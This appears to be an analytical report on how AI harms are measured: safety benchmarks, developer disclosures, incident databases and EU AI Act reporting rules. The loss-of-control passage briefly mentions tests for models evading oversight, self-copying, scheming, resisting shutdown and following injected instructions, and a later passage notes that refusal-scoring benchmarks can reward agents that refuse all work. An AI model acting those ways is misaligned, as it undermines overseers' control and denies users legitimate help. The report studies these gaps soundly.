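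Some of the remaining interpersonal measures bear on autonomy. Researchers have recorded how often people accept an AI system's suggestions, how far its advice shifts the point at which they decide, and how much control they feel they have. They have also used questionnaires on whether people feel a system treats them as less than fully human. These measures need careful interpretation because a high acceptance rate, for instance, may mean that people have stopped thinking for themselves or only that the advice is good.

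### Testing the model or the people who use it

Most tests examine a system's output without looking at anyone who uses it. Rauh and colleagues called this the "context gap". They found few evaluations of how people interact with generative AI or of its effects on society, although such studies were more common for autonomy than for most other risks. Among the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected, 57% examined the model and 43% its output, while 25% examined people's interaction with the output. (Some measures did more than one of these.)

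The most recent broad audit, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), found much the same pattern. It reviewed 210 benchmarks, including ones on fairness, privacy and robustness. In 68% of them, the tester sends the model a single message and scores its reply. These benchmarks can detect an insult, but not a harm that builds up over months of conversation.

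It is also unclear how well these scores predict harm. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one part of a system to a harm users later experienced. One of their examples is the HONEST score, the proportion of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive content. In the terms used here, it measures a hazard, not how many people read the offensive sentences or what happened to those readers. Measuring hazards is still worthwhile because it helps developers find the part of the system that needs fixing. Car makers also test brakes without waiting for a crash, but they have long experience of what happens when brakes fail, and AI developers mostly lack comparable experience with their own systems.

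Without that link, it is hard to say what score is acceptable. Only 27% of the 791 measures had a stated criterion for interpreting the result, and most of those concerned fairness. One familiar rule of thumb is that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group. No comparable rule exists for how often a chatbot may safely make a decision for its user. None of the papers discussed how to use its measures for long-term monitoring, though a few had tracked energy use or emissions through training and deployment.

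Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those came with a principled reason for their levels. They also found that 79% of benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on a binary result, such as pass or fail. On such a test, a demeaning joke and detailed encouragement to commit suicide can each count as one failure.

In 81% of the benchmarks, researchers tested only for risks they already knew about, using prompts fixed in advance. Only two looked for risks that nobody had anticipated. Developers can rerun fixed tests after every change to a model and compare the results, but a good score doesn't show that the model is safe in general. Only about a third of the benchmarks specified the limits of their coverage, so readers often have to work these out themselves. Yu and colleagues describe their exact counts as indicative because they coded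 the benchmarks by hand.

### What developers report

Developers may not use a test that exists, or may not publish its results. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued with new models to 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The models dated from 2018 to the third quarter of 2025. The study checked for coverage of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

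Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject: 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail for readers to understand and interpret the result. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, against 2.64 for outside evaluations.

Part of this gap probably comes from how the team gathered its sources. It included developers' reports whether or not they discussed social impact, but it found outside studies by searching for evaluations of social impact. A paper about bias in language models will cover bias in more detail than a general launch report. The team also scored only how much detail a report gave, so a 3 doesn't mean the evaluation was good.

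The changes over time are harder to dismiss because they come from comparing developers' reports with one another. The average score for detail on environmental impact fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Only 8% of developers' release reports included anything about the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators. Outsiders can't easily supply this information because they don't know whom a company hired or what it paid them.

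Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers, who gave several kinds of reason:

- One said that their organisation played down bias because of the political climate. The same person said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."
- Another said that companies left out environmental figures to avoid looking bad.
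- Others pointed to practical problems, including a shortage of staff and a lack of meaningful tests for most of the subjects.

Sensitive content, such as hate speech, got the most consistent attention. Interviewees said that it was easier to define and measure than the other subjects, and that companies worried about their reputations. Ten interviews can't represent the industry, and few people from outside Europe and North America took part. Still, the fall in environmental reporting supports the view that incentives matter, since developers had already shown they could produce the figures.

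This audit leaves out impacts on people and society, such as changes in trust, inequality and the concentration of authority. The taxonomy it used separates these from "base-level" impacts, which researchers can assess in the model itself, and Reuel and colleagues counted only the base level. They reasoned that wider effects depend on how and where people use a model, and that its developer may not know what other firms will build with it. It would be unfair to mark a developer down for not reporting the effects of another firm's product.

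That reason is weaker for a company that runs its own chatbot, because the company can study how customers use it. None of the audit's seven subjects covers damage to users' autonomy or judgement, so a developer that ignores such damage loses no points.

### Gaps in tests for loss of control

Although these audits might suggest that the field studies catastrophic risks at the expense of social ones, an audit of six well-known public benchmarks found almost the opposite. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out what developers of the most powerful models should assess. The code lists 13 capabilities, such as planning a cyberattack, and nine tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. The team checked a language model's judgements against those of human experts on 597 questions,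 then used the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to match each question to these categories.

More than half the questions fell under "tendency to hallucinate", which means presenting false or unsupported information as fact, and 29% fell under discriminatory bias. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research, three capabilities central to fears about losing control of AI. Five questions covered "autonomy", which in the code means an AI system's ability to act without human oversight, so a reader looking for harms to *human* autonomy could easily misread that entry.

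Even the well-covered categories are measured more narrowly than they appear to be. Most of the "hallucination" questions came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, because the team counted wrong answers to factual questions as hallucinations. Most of the 813 questions on misalignment with human values tested knowledge of ethical theories. One benchmark, BBQ, supplied 96% of the questions on bias.

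The team also grouped the categories into four large risks, and 88% of the questions fell under "harmful manipulation". This heading is even more misleading than "interpersonal harm", because the team included hallucination and bias in this group. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, tested whether a model could manipulate, persuade or deceive.

The zeros partly reflect which benchmarks Prandi and colleagues chose. Nobody designed MMLU, for example, to detect a model that copies itself. They selected benchmarks mainly because leading developers cited them in public documents, and they acknowledge leaving out specialised private tests by groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Their result therefore doesn't show that nobody tested for loss of control, only that a regulator who relied on these six benchmarks would learn almost nothing about it.

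Researchers have since built many more tests of this kind. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks for AI agents, which can use tools and take actions. The benchmarks were published between April 2023 and March 2026, with the sharpest growth in 2025. The paper rates coverage of autonomy and control risks as moderate to high, and of risks from several agents acting together as high. Companies also test for some of these dangers under their own risk frameworks.

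Only six of the 40 benchmarks focus on an agent's own tendencies, such as scheming or resisting shutdown. Most of the others involve a harmful request, a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or email, or trouble between agents. Only five benchmarks use real tools in isolated software containers or run on live systems, and unsafe behaviour tends to be more common in more realistic tests. In 24 of the benchmarks, researchers measured safety without checking whether the agent could still do useful work, so an agent that refused every task could get a perfect score.

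The tests may also give different rankings of which models are safest. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. They got 0.10, no more than unrelated rankings would produce by chance. Perfect agreement was unlikely because the benchmarks test different risks, but a developer could still choose the benchmark on which its own model does well.

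The growth in agent benchmarks has added little measurement of the harms in the previous section. None of the ten risk categories that Li and colleagues used covers a person's dignity or ability to judge. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, appears only in a narrower form, where an agent carries out a harmful request to please the user.

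### Tests that look for a forbidden answer

Many safety benchmarks give a model requests it should refuse. One of the best known is *AILuminate* (2025), built by the industry consortium MLCommons. Its first full version tests chatbots with prompts designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable behaviour in 12 hazard categories: violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, non-violent crime, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property, sexual content and specialised advice. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) takes its categories from regulations and policies, and reports how often a model refuses requests in each.

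This design works for harms that appear in a single answer. If someone asks for instructions for making a nerve agent, a good model should refuse, and a judge can tell from the text whether it did. The method needs both a recognisably bad request and a recognisably bad answer, and some harms involve neither. For example, a student might ask a chatbot to outline every essay for a year and gradually lose the ability to plan one. Each request is reasonable, and refusing the first would only have made the chatbot less useful. Each outline may also be excellent, so a tester who scored all of them would find nothing wrong.

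Some dignity harms fit the method better, because a judge can recognise a slur or a demeaning caricature. Others appear only when someone compares answers. If a chatbot suggests lower-paid jobs to users with women's names, each suggestion may look sensible on its own.

A benchmark that includes a category of harm doesn't necessarily measure that harm well. *AIR-Bench 2024* includes political persuasion, which can damage people's autonomy, and models refused requests in this category less often than in most others. But many people have legitimate reasons to ask for a persuasive speech, so a low refusal rate is hard to interpret. It also doesn't show whether a chatbot shifts the views of someone who asked a neutral question about taxes.

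In medicine, a refusal can be harmful. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) describes NOHARM, a benchmark of 1,100 tasks based on primary-care doctors' consultations with specialists. It uses 12,747 expert annotations to judge the recommendations of 20 language models and four clinical AI tools. Up to 24.6% of cases carried a potential for severe harm, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. A check for forbidden sentences would miss an answer that fails to recommend an urgent scan, and a benchmark that rewards refusals would count a refusal as a success even though it also omits the scan.

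Searching a benchmark more thoroughly won't reveal harms that it leaves out. Some studies have found that automated attacks expose more weaknesses on standard benchmarks, at lower cost, than human testers do. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) argues that these comparisons measure how well an attacker searches a set of harms that developers chose in advance. It gives the example of a current open-weight model whose harmful responses to non-English prompts had been missed by English benchmarks. The paper proposes bringing in testers who use AI in different settings from its developers.

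Weighting the scores can make refusal tests more informative. Yu and colleagues suggest this adjustment:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × how common such requests are

They applied the formula to results from *AIR-Bench 2024* for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and used a large collection of real chatbot conversations to estimate how common each kind of request was. The model refused 95.1% of requests for hateful content and 80.6% of requests for sexual content, so it was about four times as likely to comply with requests for sexual content. Those requests were also far more common. After adjusting for this, the estimated rates were about 7 in 100,000 queries for hateful content and 1,150 in 100,000 for sexual content, which is more than 150 times as high. The formula can't be applied to the student who stops planning essays, however, because there is no class of bad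 requests to count.

Some newer benchmarks score the quality of an answer instead. *No-Harm-Jury* has a panel of language models rate medical answers on seven dimensions, including harm to autonomy. It cites another recent benchmark, DarkPatterns-LLM, which also has an autonomy category. Other researchers have begun to test how well chatbots support their users' agency.

Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers, in which some conversations run over several turns and some teenagers only hint at their problem. A language model rated the replies on a scale for assessing therapists, and its ratings exactly matched an expert's on 77% of a sample of 30 items. The team weighted the results by severity and estimated how many teenagers use each chatbot for such advice. In scenarios about suicide attempts, 12.5% of replies from each of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude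 Sonnet 5 fell below "good". The estimated burden of potential harm was nonetheless about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The team estimated how many conversations go badly, but did not follow any teenagers to see what happened to them.

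## What do AI incident databases record, and what do they miss?

Incident databases record events in which AI has caused harm or nearly did, whereas benchmarks mostly test systems before they hurt anyone. The best-known public databases are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy. All three depend on reports published by others, mainly in the news, so journalists make the first selection of incidents.

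### How an event gets into a database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in November 2020. Anyone can submit a published report of an AI system behaving badly, and the Responsible AI Collaborative, the non-profit behind the database, also looks for cases. Editors review the reports and group those that describe the same incident. By October 2025 the AIID held more than 1,200 incidents, 279 of them added that year, according to Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025).

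The definitions in the table come mainly from *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025), which describes the AIID's own practice, and *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025).

| Collection | Who selects events | What counts as an incident |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Human editors, from public submissions and their own searches | An alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system |
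| AIAAIC Repository | Human editors, from media, legal, research and other reports | A sudden event that becomes public and involves a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis |
| OECD monitor | Software, from public reports | An event in which AI harms people, rights, property or the environment |

How a database defines an incident affects what it records. AIID editors can include harms that are only alleged. They also include near-harms, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. Globaia's summary of the OECD's scheme lists near misses under "hazards" instead, so the same event can be an incident in one collection and not in the other. AIAAIC's definition requires an event to be sudden and public, which rules out harms that build up slowly or that nobody hears about, but its repository also holds entries labelled "issues".

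Editors must also decide where one incident ends and the next begins. The Dutch tax authority relied on a risk-prediction system when it wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly when the faulty part of the system came into use. The end of the harm is equally hard to date, because some families fell into debt and some children went into foster care. The AIID treats all this as one incident. A simple count therefore gives it the same weight as the AIID's entry for a single deepfake (a realistic AI-made video, image or recording) of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president.

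If millions of people use the same chatbot, even a rare error can affect thousands of them in nearly the same way. The editors have proposed recording such cases as "variants" of a known incident. They also accept incidents in which AI harms society as a whole, even if no single person can show an injury, but they find these the hardest to analyse and compare.

### Tangible and intangible harm

The AIID's entries are more useful when sorted by type of harm. The most prominent scheme came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Hoffmann and Frase developed it in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), after their team had spent a year annotating about 100 incidents.

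CSET defines an AI harm by four elements: an entity, such as a person, company or place; a harm that the entity suffered or could have suffered; an AI system; and a direct link between the system and the harm. The link exists only if the harm would not have happened without the system's behaviour. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not set the brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but this was not an AI harm because the AI did not cause the crash. The following year, one of Uber's autonomous cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. That death does count as an AI harm, since the software had trouble recognising jaywalkers.

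This test stops analysts from blaming AI for every accident that happens near it. But it is hard to apply to gradual harms such as lost writing skill, because a news report can't show how well someone would write today if they had never used a chatbot.

Hoffmann and Frase then divided harms into two groups. *Tangible* harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, is material, so outsiders can observe and verify it. *Intangible* harm usually can't be observed directly, even when its causes and effects can. Their example is a child who sees a violent video on YouTube. An onlooker may see the video and the child's tears, but the child could be harmed without crying, and the harm would be hard to verify afterwards.

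The division was meant to produce consistent data, and the annotators' experience supported it. They agreed most readily about deaths and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had occurred. In one case, a Scottish football club used an AI camera to follow the ball during broadcasts. At a match in October 2020, it kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed the action. Some people might say the fans were only disappointed, while others might say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. They would be disagreeing about what counts as harm, since everyone already agrees on what the camera did.

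For their work on the AIID, Hoffmann and Frase kept all the tangible categories: physical injury, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. They counted even scraped skin as an injury. They chose to record only three types of intangible harm:

- detrimental content, such as misinformation and hate speech
- different treatment of people because of a protected characteristic, such as race
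- harm to civil liberties, civil rights, human rights or democratic norms

They chose these harms because the harms occurred fairly often in the AIID, interested researchers and policymakers, and could be assessed by annotators with reasonable certainty. They wrote that privacy violations and psychological harm were also relevant and might be added in future editions.

The last reason is sensible for a small team that wants reliable data, but it means that the harms people find hardest to judge are the least likely to have a category. The first reason is circular, like the occupational codes described earlier, because harms that journalists rarely cover will not appear often in a database built from journalism. Anyone who used the annotations to compare harms would find many rights violations and no category for psychological harm, however many incidents had caused distress.

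Human autonomy also has no category in CSET's or the OECD's list, according to a comparison of taxonomies by Abercrombie and colleagues. The OECD's psychological category does include the manipulation of people's preferences. The AI Incident Database hosts CSET's questions for annotators, which include "autonomy", but the word there refers to the AI system's autonomy, as it does in the EU's Code of Practice.

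CSET's tangible and intangible harm groups are also hard to compare. For tangible harms, annotators separated harms that happened from near misses and from harms that might happen later. They didn't do this for intangible harms because the distinction was unclear and the reports often lacked detail. A biased output that led to someone losing a job is therefore counted the same way as one that only might have.

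The annotations also cover only part of the database. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET classifications out of more than 750. In October 2025, when the AIID had more than 1,200 incidents, Hoffmann still put the number classified at "more than 200", so at least four-fifths probably had no CSET classification.

### Why "autonomy" came first

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues made one of the most detailed counts of harms from generative AI. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who catalogued benchmarks for AI agents.) The count combines the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository and includes only the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. It leaves out the OECD monitor, which selects events automatically and defines incidents more broadly, for those reasons.

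The list of harms combines the taxonomies of Abercrombie and colleagues and Weidinger and colleagues, and adds a separate category for privacy and security. Two researchers practised coding on a random tenth of the incidents, then coded the rest independently and met regularly to resolve every disagreement.

The largest of the 12 categories was autonomy, with 178 entries. Of these, 108 were impersonation or identity theft, and 69 were losses of intellectual property or of *personality rights*, which let people control the commercial use of their name or likeness. Only one was a loss of autonomy or agency, meaning that someone became less able to make informed decisions or pursue goals. A reader who saw only the total might wrongly take it as evidence that chatbots often manipulate people or make decisions for them.

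| Category | Entries | Largest type | Other types in the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 178 | Impersonation or identity theft (108) | Loss of autonomy or agency (1) |
| Misinformation | 84 | Spreading false beliefs (68) | Erosion of trust in public information (6) |
| Societal and cultural | 80 | Overburdening ecosystems (26) | Loss of creativity or critical thinking (19) |
| Psychological | 69 | Sexualisation (46) | Over-reliance (1), addiction (1) |
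| Human rights and civil liberties | 14 | Erosion of due process (13) | Loss of benefits or entitlements (1) |

Autonomy ranks first because AIAAIC's taxonomy, the source of the category, defines it to include control over one's "identity and/or output" as well as the ability to make decisions. This is defensible, because a person whose voice has been cloned no longer controls what they appear to say. But impersonation seldom damages the victim's ability to form values and act on them, and some of the victims were companies. Weidinger and colleagues put voice impersonation scams under malicious use. If impersonation and property rights had their own categories, autonomy would fall to last place with one entry, behind environmental harm with two.

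In Li and Bickersteth's *Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), 13 of the 14 human rights entries concern due process, so the category contains almost nothing about surveillance or discrimination. In one case, Colorado lawyer Zachariah Crabill filed a motion citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Li and Bickersteth recorded harm to Crabill's reputation and to his client's rights.

### The rules behind the totals

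The coders treated an incident as a single event, as their sources did. They did not try to assess its longer-term effects, which they considered too speculative because generative AI was changing so quickly. For example, a system trained on copyrighted art may infringe copyright today and lower the value of artists' work over the next decade, but the coders would record only the infringement.

The coders were more willing to speculate about individual events. If a report did not make clear whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst. For example, when a woman euthanised her dog after a chatbot convinced her to, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong and had harmed her badly. Each rule is defensible, but together they favour sudden harms, because only sudden harms can be counted on the basis of an assumption.

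They also recorded at most two harms per incident, choosing the most severe based on who was harmed and how badly. The category totals add up to 802, so if every incident received at least one code, about 300 received two and about 200 received one. The limit could therefore have hidden further harms in the roughly 60% of incidents that received two codes.

In one incident in the data, high school students made a deepfake of their principal threatening Black students. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues group it with the impersonations, so they can record only one other harm for it. That could be the damage to the principal's reputation, the fear the video could cause among Black students, or the insult to those students' standing as equals. A harm that always ranked third would never appear in the totals, even if it were present in every incident.

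AIAAIC's taxonomy has a code for "dignity loss" under human rights and civil liberties. It covers disrespect or a perceived loss of value that leads to consequences such as withdrawal, lost relationships or public stigma. This is narrower than a dignity harm, which doesn't require any further consequence. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues built their first list of codes from that taxonomy, but their published chart shows no dignity entries. The chart omits unused codes, and they don't mention removing this one when they describe their main revisions to the list. Most likely the code was available and the two coders never used it, though they may have dropped it earlier.

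The 499 incidents probably included dignity harms, even though the total for that category is zero. The chart has 48 entries for toxic content, 46 for sexualisation (largely pornographic deepfakes of people who had not consented), 22 for defamation and 12 for stereotyping. Many of these incidents probably denied someone's standing as an equal, but the coders filed them under other categories.

The same rules affect the study's main finding, that most of the harm falls on people who were not using the AI system. This finding is consistent with malicious use being the most common cause in the data, with 198 cases. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, by Velázquez and colleagues (2024), found instead that most harm fell on the person using the system. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues attribute the difference to the nature of generative AI. They also acknowledge that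 the slow harms missing from their data, including addiction, isolation and weaker critical thinking, may fall mostly on users. A fuller record could therefore change their main finding.

### Adding psychological and epistemic harm

The AIID's size now makes it hard to annotate by hand. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT FutureTech, told TIME that the lack of a comprehensive structure makes it very difficult to see patterns across the whole database. Mylius and colleagues built the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify the reports. It covers 1,600 AIID incidents, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

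The tracker began with 10 harm categories based on CSET's and now has 13. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists the three additions as psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The model rates every incident in every category on a five-level scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The tracker can therefore record several types of harm from one incident, whereas a two-harm limit can force a choice between, say, financial loss and distress.

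The lowest severity rating, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a total for epistemic harm that included it would count every incident in the tracker. The model's ratings are also based only on the reports. A news story about a deepfake usually describes the video and who posted it, but seldom covers how many viewers believed it or whether they came to trust genuine videos less. The model's rating of epistemic harm is then a guess based on the content.

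The model's accuracy is also unclear. The project reports that the model agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and says an article on this is forthcoming. Its main page still says that a systematic validation study is not complete. Agreement between experts may be a low standard for intangible harms, given the disagreements among CSET's annotators. The model might also identify deaths very reliably and epistemic harm poorly, a difference that an overall figure could hide.

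The tracker's creators warn that it does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. Adding an epistemic category therefore helps with a fake news broadcast but not with a gradual decline in people's ability to judge the news, because the decline is not an incident the model can rate.

The AI Incident Database's editors have made a similar change. In their round-up for August to October 2025, they announced that they had begun to track "epistemic integrity harms" more actively. They wanted to describe how convincing fakes change the conditions under which people interpret what they see, as well as the false content itself. They listed 38 related incidents. Each is a particular event, but someone reading them together may notice a wider effect that no single report describes.

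### What incident counts can show

Unlike a list of imagined risks, incident data gives investigators real events to examine, and a database can alert developers to a failure before they repeat it. Aviation authorities have long collected incident reports for similar reasons. The AIID's founders took inspiration from a cybersecurity programme that gives each known software flaw a standard identifier, so that people can tell when they are discussing the same flaw.

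The cases also show how harm happens. Hoffmann identified six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional, from more than 200 annotated incidents, then checked them against another 200 chosen at random. One is "integration harm", in which an AI system has harmful side effects because of where it is deployed. Developers who only test models for errors could miss this harm, because the system may work as intended.

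Incidents can reveal harms that are missing from existing taxonomies. While coding incidents, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues kept finding cases in which AI-generated material overwhelmed venues meant for human work. For example, several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that they closed their online submission forms. Earlier taxonomies covered the long-term loss of creativity, but not the immediate burden on the editors who had to sort through the stories. The team added a category for this harm, "overburdening ecosystems", and used it 26 times.

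A shared scheme also makes different collections easier to compare, which was the main purpose of CSET's framework. Comparison has been difficult. Hoffmann and Frase found that the AIID and AIAAIC both showed a steep rise but gave very different totals. They thought different definitions and collection methods probably explained the gap.

These uses don't require a representative database, but claims about how common a harm is do, and the evidence suggests that the databases are far from representative. In March 2023, more than 99% of the AIID's reports were in English. Sensational and familiar subjects, such as deepfakes of famous people, attract more coverage than a poorly chosen training dataset. People who use AI at work or university without permission have a reason to hide it. Hoffmann warned that the AIID over-represents incidents that grab attention or fit current debates. Impersonation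 incidents do both, which may explain part of their lead in the count of 499.

The same caution applies to trends. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found in the tracker's data that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose between 2021 and 2025, while the share due to unreliable or incapable systems fell. Generators of images, video and voices now account for about half of reported incidents. The first trend is plausible, because cheap voice cloning has very likely led to more fraud. But the falling share for unreliable systems does not show that they are causing less harm. If such failures rose from 50 in 100 incidents to 100 in 400, their share would halve even though their number had doubled.

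Analysts also can't calculate a rate from these records, because nobody knows the total number of conversations, images or decisions from which the AIID's incidents are drawn. Waymo's crashes, by contrast, can be divided by miles driven. The lack of a rate limits Hoffmann's conclusion that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capability. The database shows that simple, single-purpose systems have hurt people, but to compare their risk with that of more capable models, an analyst would need to know how widely people use each kind.

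A count needs checking even if it is used only as a minimum, because the totals for the 499 incidents mix confirmed harms with possible ones that the coders assumed under their worst-case rule. We also can't tell from the single entry for lost agency how many cases occurred, as in the invented example of lost judgement.

Better sources would fix some of these problems. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes criticism that news reports lack the detail developers need to avoid repeating a mistake. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) found that developers and users report too little. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, is developing a confidential repository, which may attract cases that companies would not make public. New laws that require companies to report serious incidents should also reduce the dependence on journalists.

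More reporting will do little to capture harms that don't occur as distinct events. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim consider systems that would collect information about both safety and rights, but they also define an incident as an event that harmed, or could have harmed, people, property or the environment. Hoffmann excluded several harms from her analysis because they rarely appear as separate incidents, including damage to education from overreliance on AI and to human relationships from AI companions.

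## Which harms must be reported or tested for by law?

Reporting laws can reveal cases that journalists never hear about, because companies have to draw on their own records. Wei and Heim noted that in July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws. Each law defines what companies must report, and official statistics will include only cases that fit the definition.

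### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places many of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 requires the providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four outcomes:

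- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The rights category looks very broad. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects human dignity in its first article, and many rights breaches cause no injury or financial loss. The legal analysis *AI Act incident notification* infers from the word "any" that the four categories have no order of importance and that meeting one is enough to require a report. On that reading, a provider might have to report a hiring system that unlawfully rejected a single applicant because of her ethnicity.

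The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) takes a narrower view and would limit reports of rights breaches to those that significantly interfere with Charter rights on a large scale. The part of the definition that covers fundamental rights omits the word "serious", but the Commission argues that the word still applies because Article 73 covers only serious incidents. It also reasons that without this limit, authorities would receive many reports that require no action from them.

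The draft's "large scale" requirement makes the test for rights harder to meet than the test for property. Damage to property can be serious if it leaves one item unusable and exceeds 5% of the purchase price, so a provider might have to report the loss of a single machine. The draft has no equivalent figure for how many people's rights must be affected to count as "large scale". One wrongly refused loan, which the draft uses as an example of indirect harm from AI, would probably not meet the requirement.

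The Commission's three examples of reportable breaches are a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, a credit system that excludes people with certain names or addresses, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. All three involve differences between groups, which benchmarks already cover better than most harms, and none involves damage to someone's ability to choose or judge.

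Some psychological harm counts under the health limb, but the draft describes it as a serious disease that impairs significant life activities. Providers must report a "widespread infringement" within two days, compared with 15 days for most incidents. This can include harm to society, such as damage to the functioning of democratic institutions. But the infringement must also meet one of the four limbs, so the category shortens the reporting deadline without adding a new kind of harm.

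Article 73's reporting duty is harder to apply to systems that work as intended. The draft's examples of incidents and malfunctions are misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. If an AI system steers pupils' lessons exactly as designed, and after a year the pupils are worse at planning an essay, the provider may see nothing to report because nothing has broken down. Article 73 does not cover most companion chatbots, because they are not on the list of high-risk uses.

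Reporting under Article 73 will also start later than planned. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* describes an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, partly to give companies time to obtain the technical standards they need to comply. Because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, it will have little practical effect before those dates. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft after the amendment.

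### When manipulation is illegal

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses of AI. One ban, in force since February 2025, comes close to describing an autonomy harm. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. This must also cause *significant harm*, or be reasonably likely to.

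Suppose a companion app tells lonely users that it will be hurt if they log off, and many stay for another 20 minutes. If the app misled them into staying, they have arguably already suffered an autonomy harm. Under Article 5, a regulator would also need to show significant harm, such as damage to their health or finances. The Act's introductory text allows for harms that build up over time, so the regulator could point to months of lost sleep. But if the app only steered users each night into choices they would have rejected on reflection, the ban might not apply.

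The condition makes sense because a ban with no harm threshold could catch many advertisers, charities and political campaigns, which all try to influence people in ways that people don't fully notice. Regulators would also have to decide how much influence is too much, which philosophers disagree about.

Two newer bans, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, take a different approach. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, describes them as covering AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent or child sexual abuse material. The law can treat an intimate image made without consent as a wrong in itself, without measuring the victim's distress, much as most people judge the man who napped in a stranger's bed. This approach works well when there is an image and a clear rule about consent. A similar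 rule would be harder to write for the companion app, because its users did agree to talk to it.

### Assessing rights before a system is used

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they use it. These organisations include public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what specific harms those people face and what the organisation will do if the harms occur, then report the results to the authorities. Because organisations have to consider harms in advance, they can identify some that never become incidents.

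The duty will apply from 2 December 2027. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invited comments by 15 January 2027 on a questionnaire for these organisations. How useful the assessments are will depend heavily on the questions, because an organisation in a hurry is unlikely to look for harms the form doesn't mention.

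*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded researchers that avoids adding different harms together. Researchers rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, with no numeric scores and no averaging across rights. If a welfare system poses a very high risk to claimants' dignity and low risks to five other rights, an average would make it look fairly safe, while separate ratings would still show the high risk to dignity. However, the method can't rank two systems if one is worse for dignity and the other for privacy.

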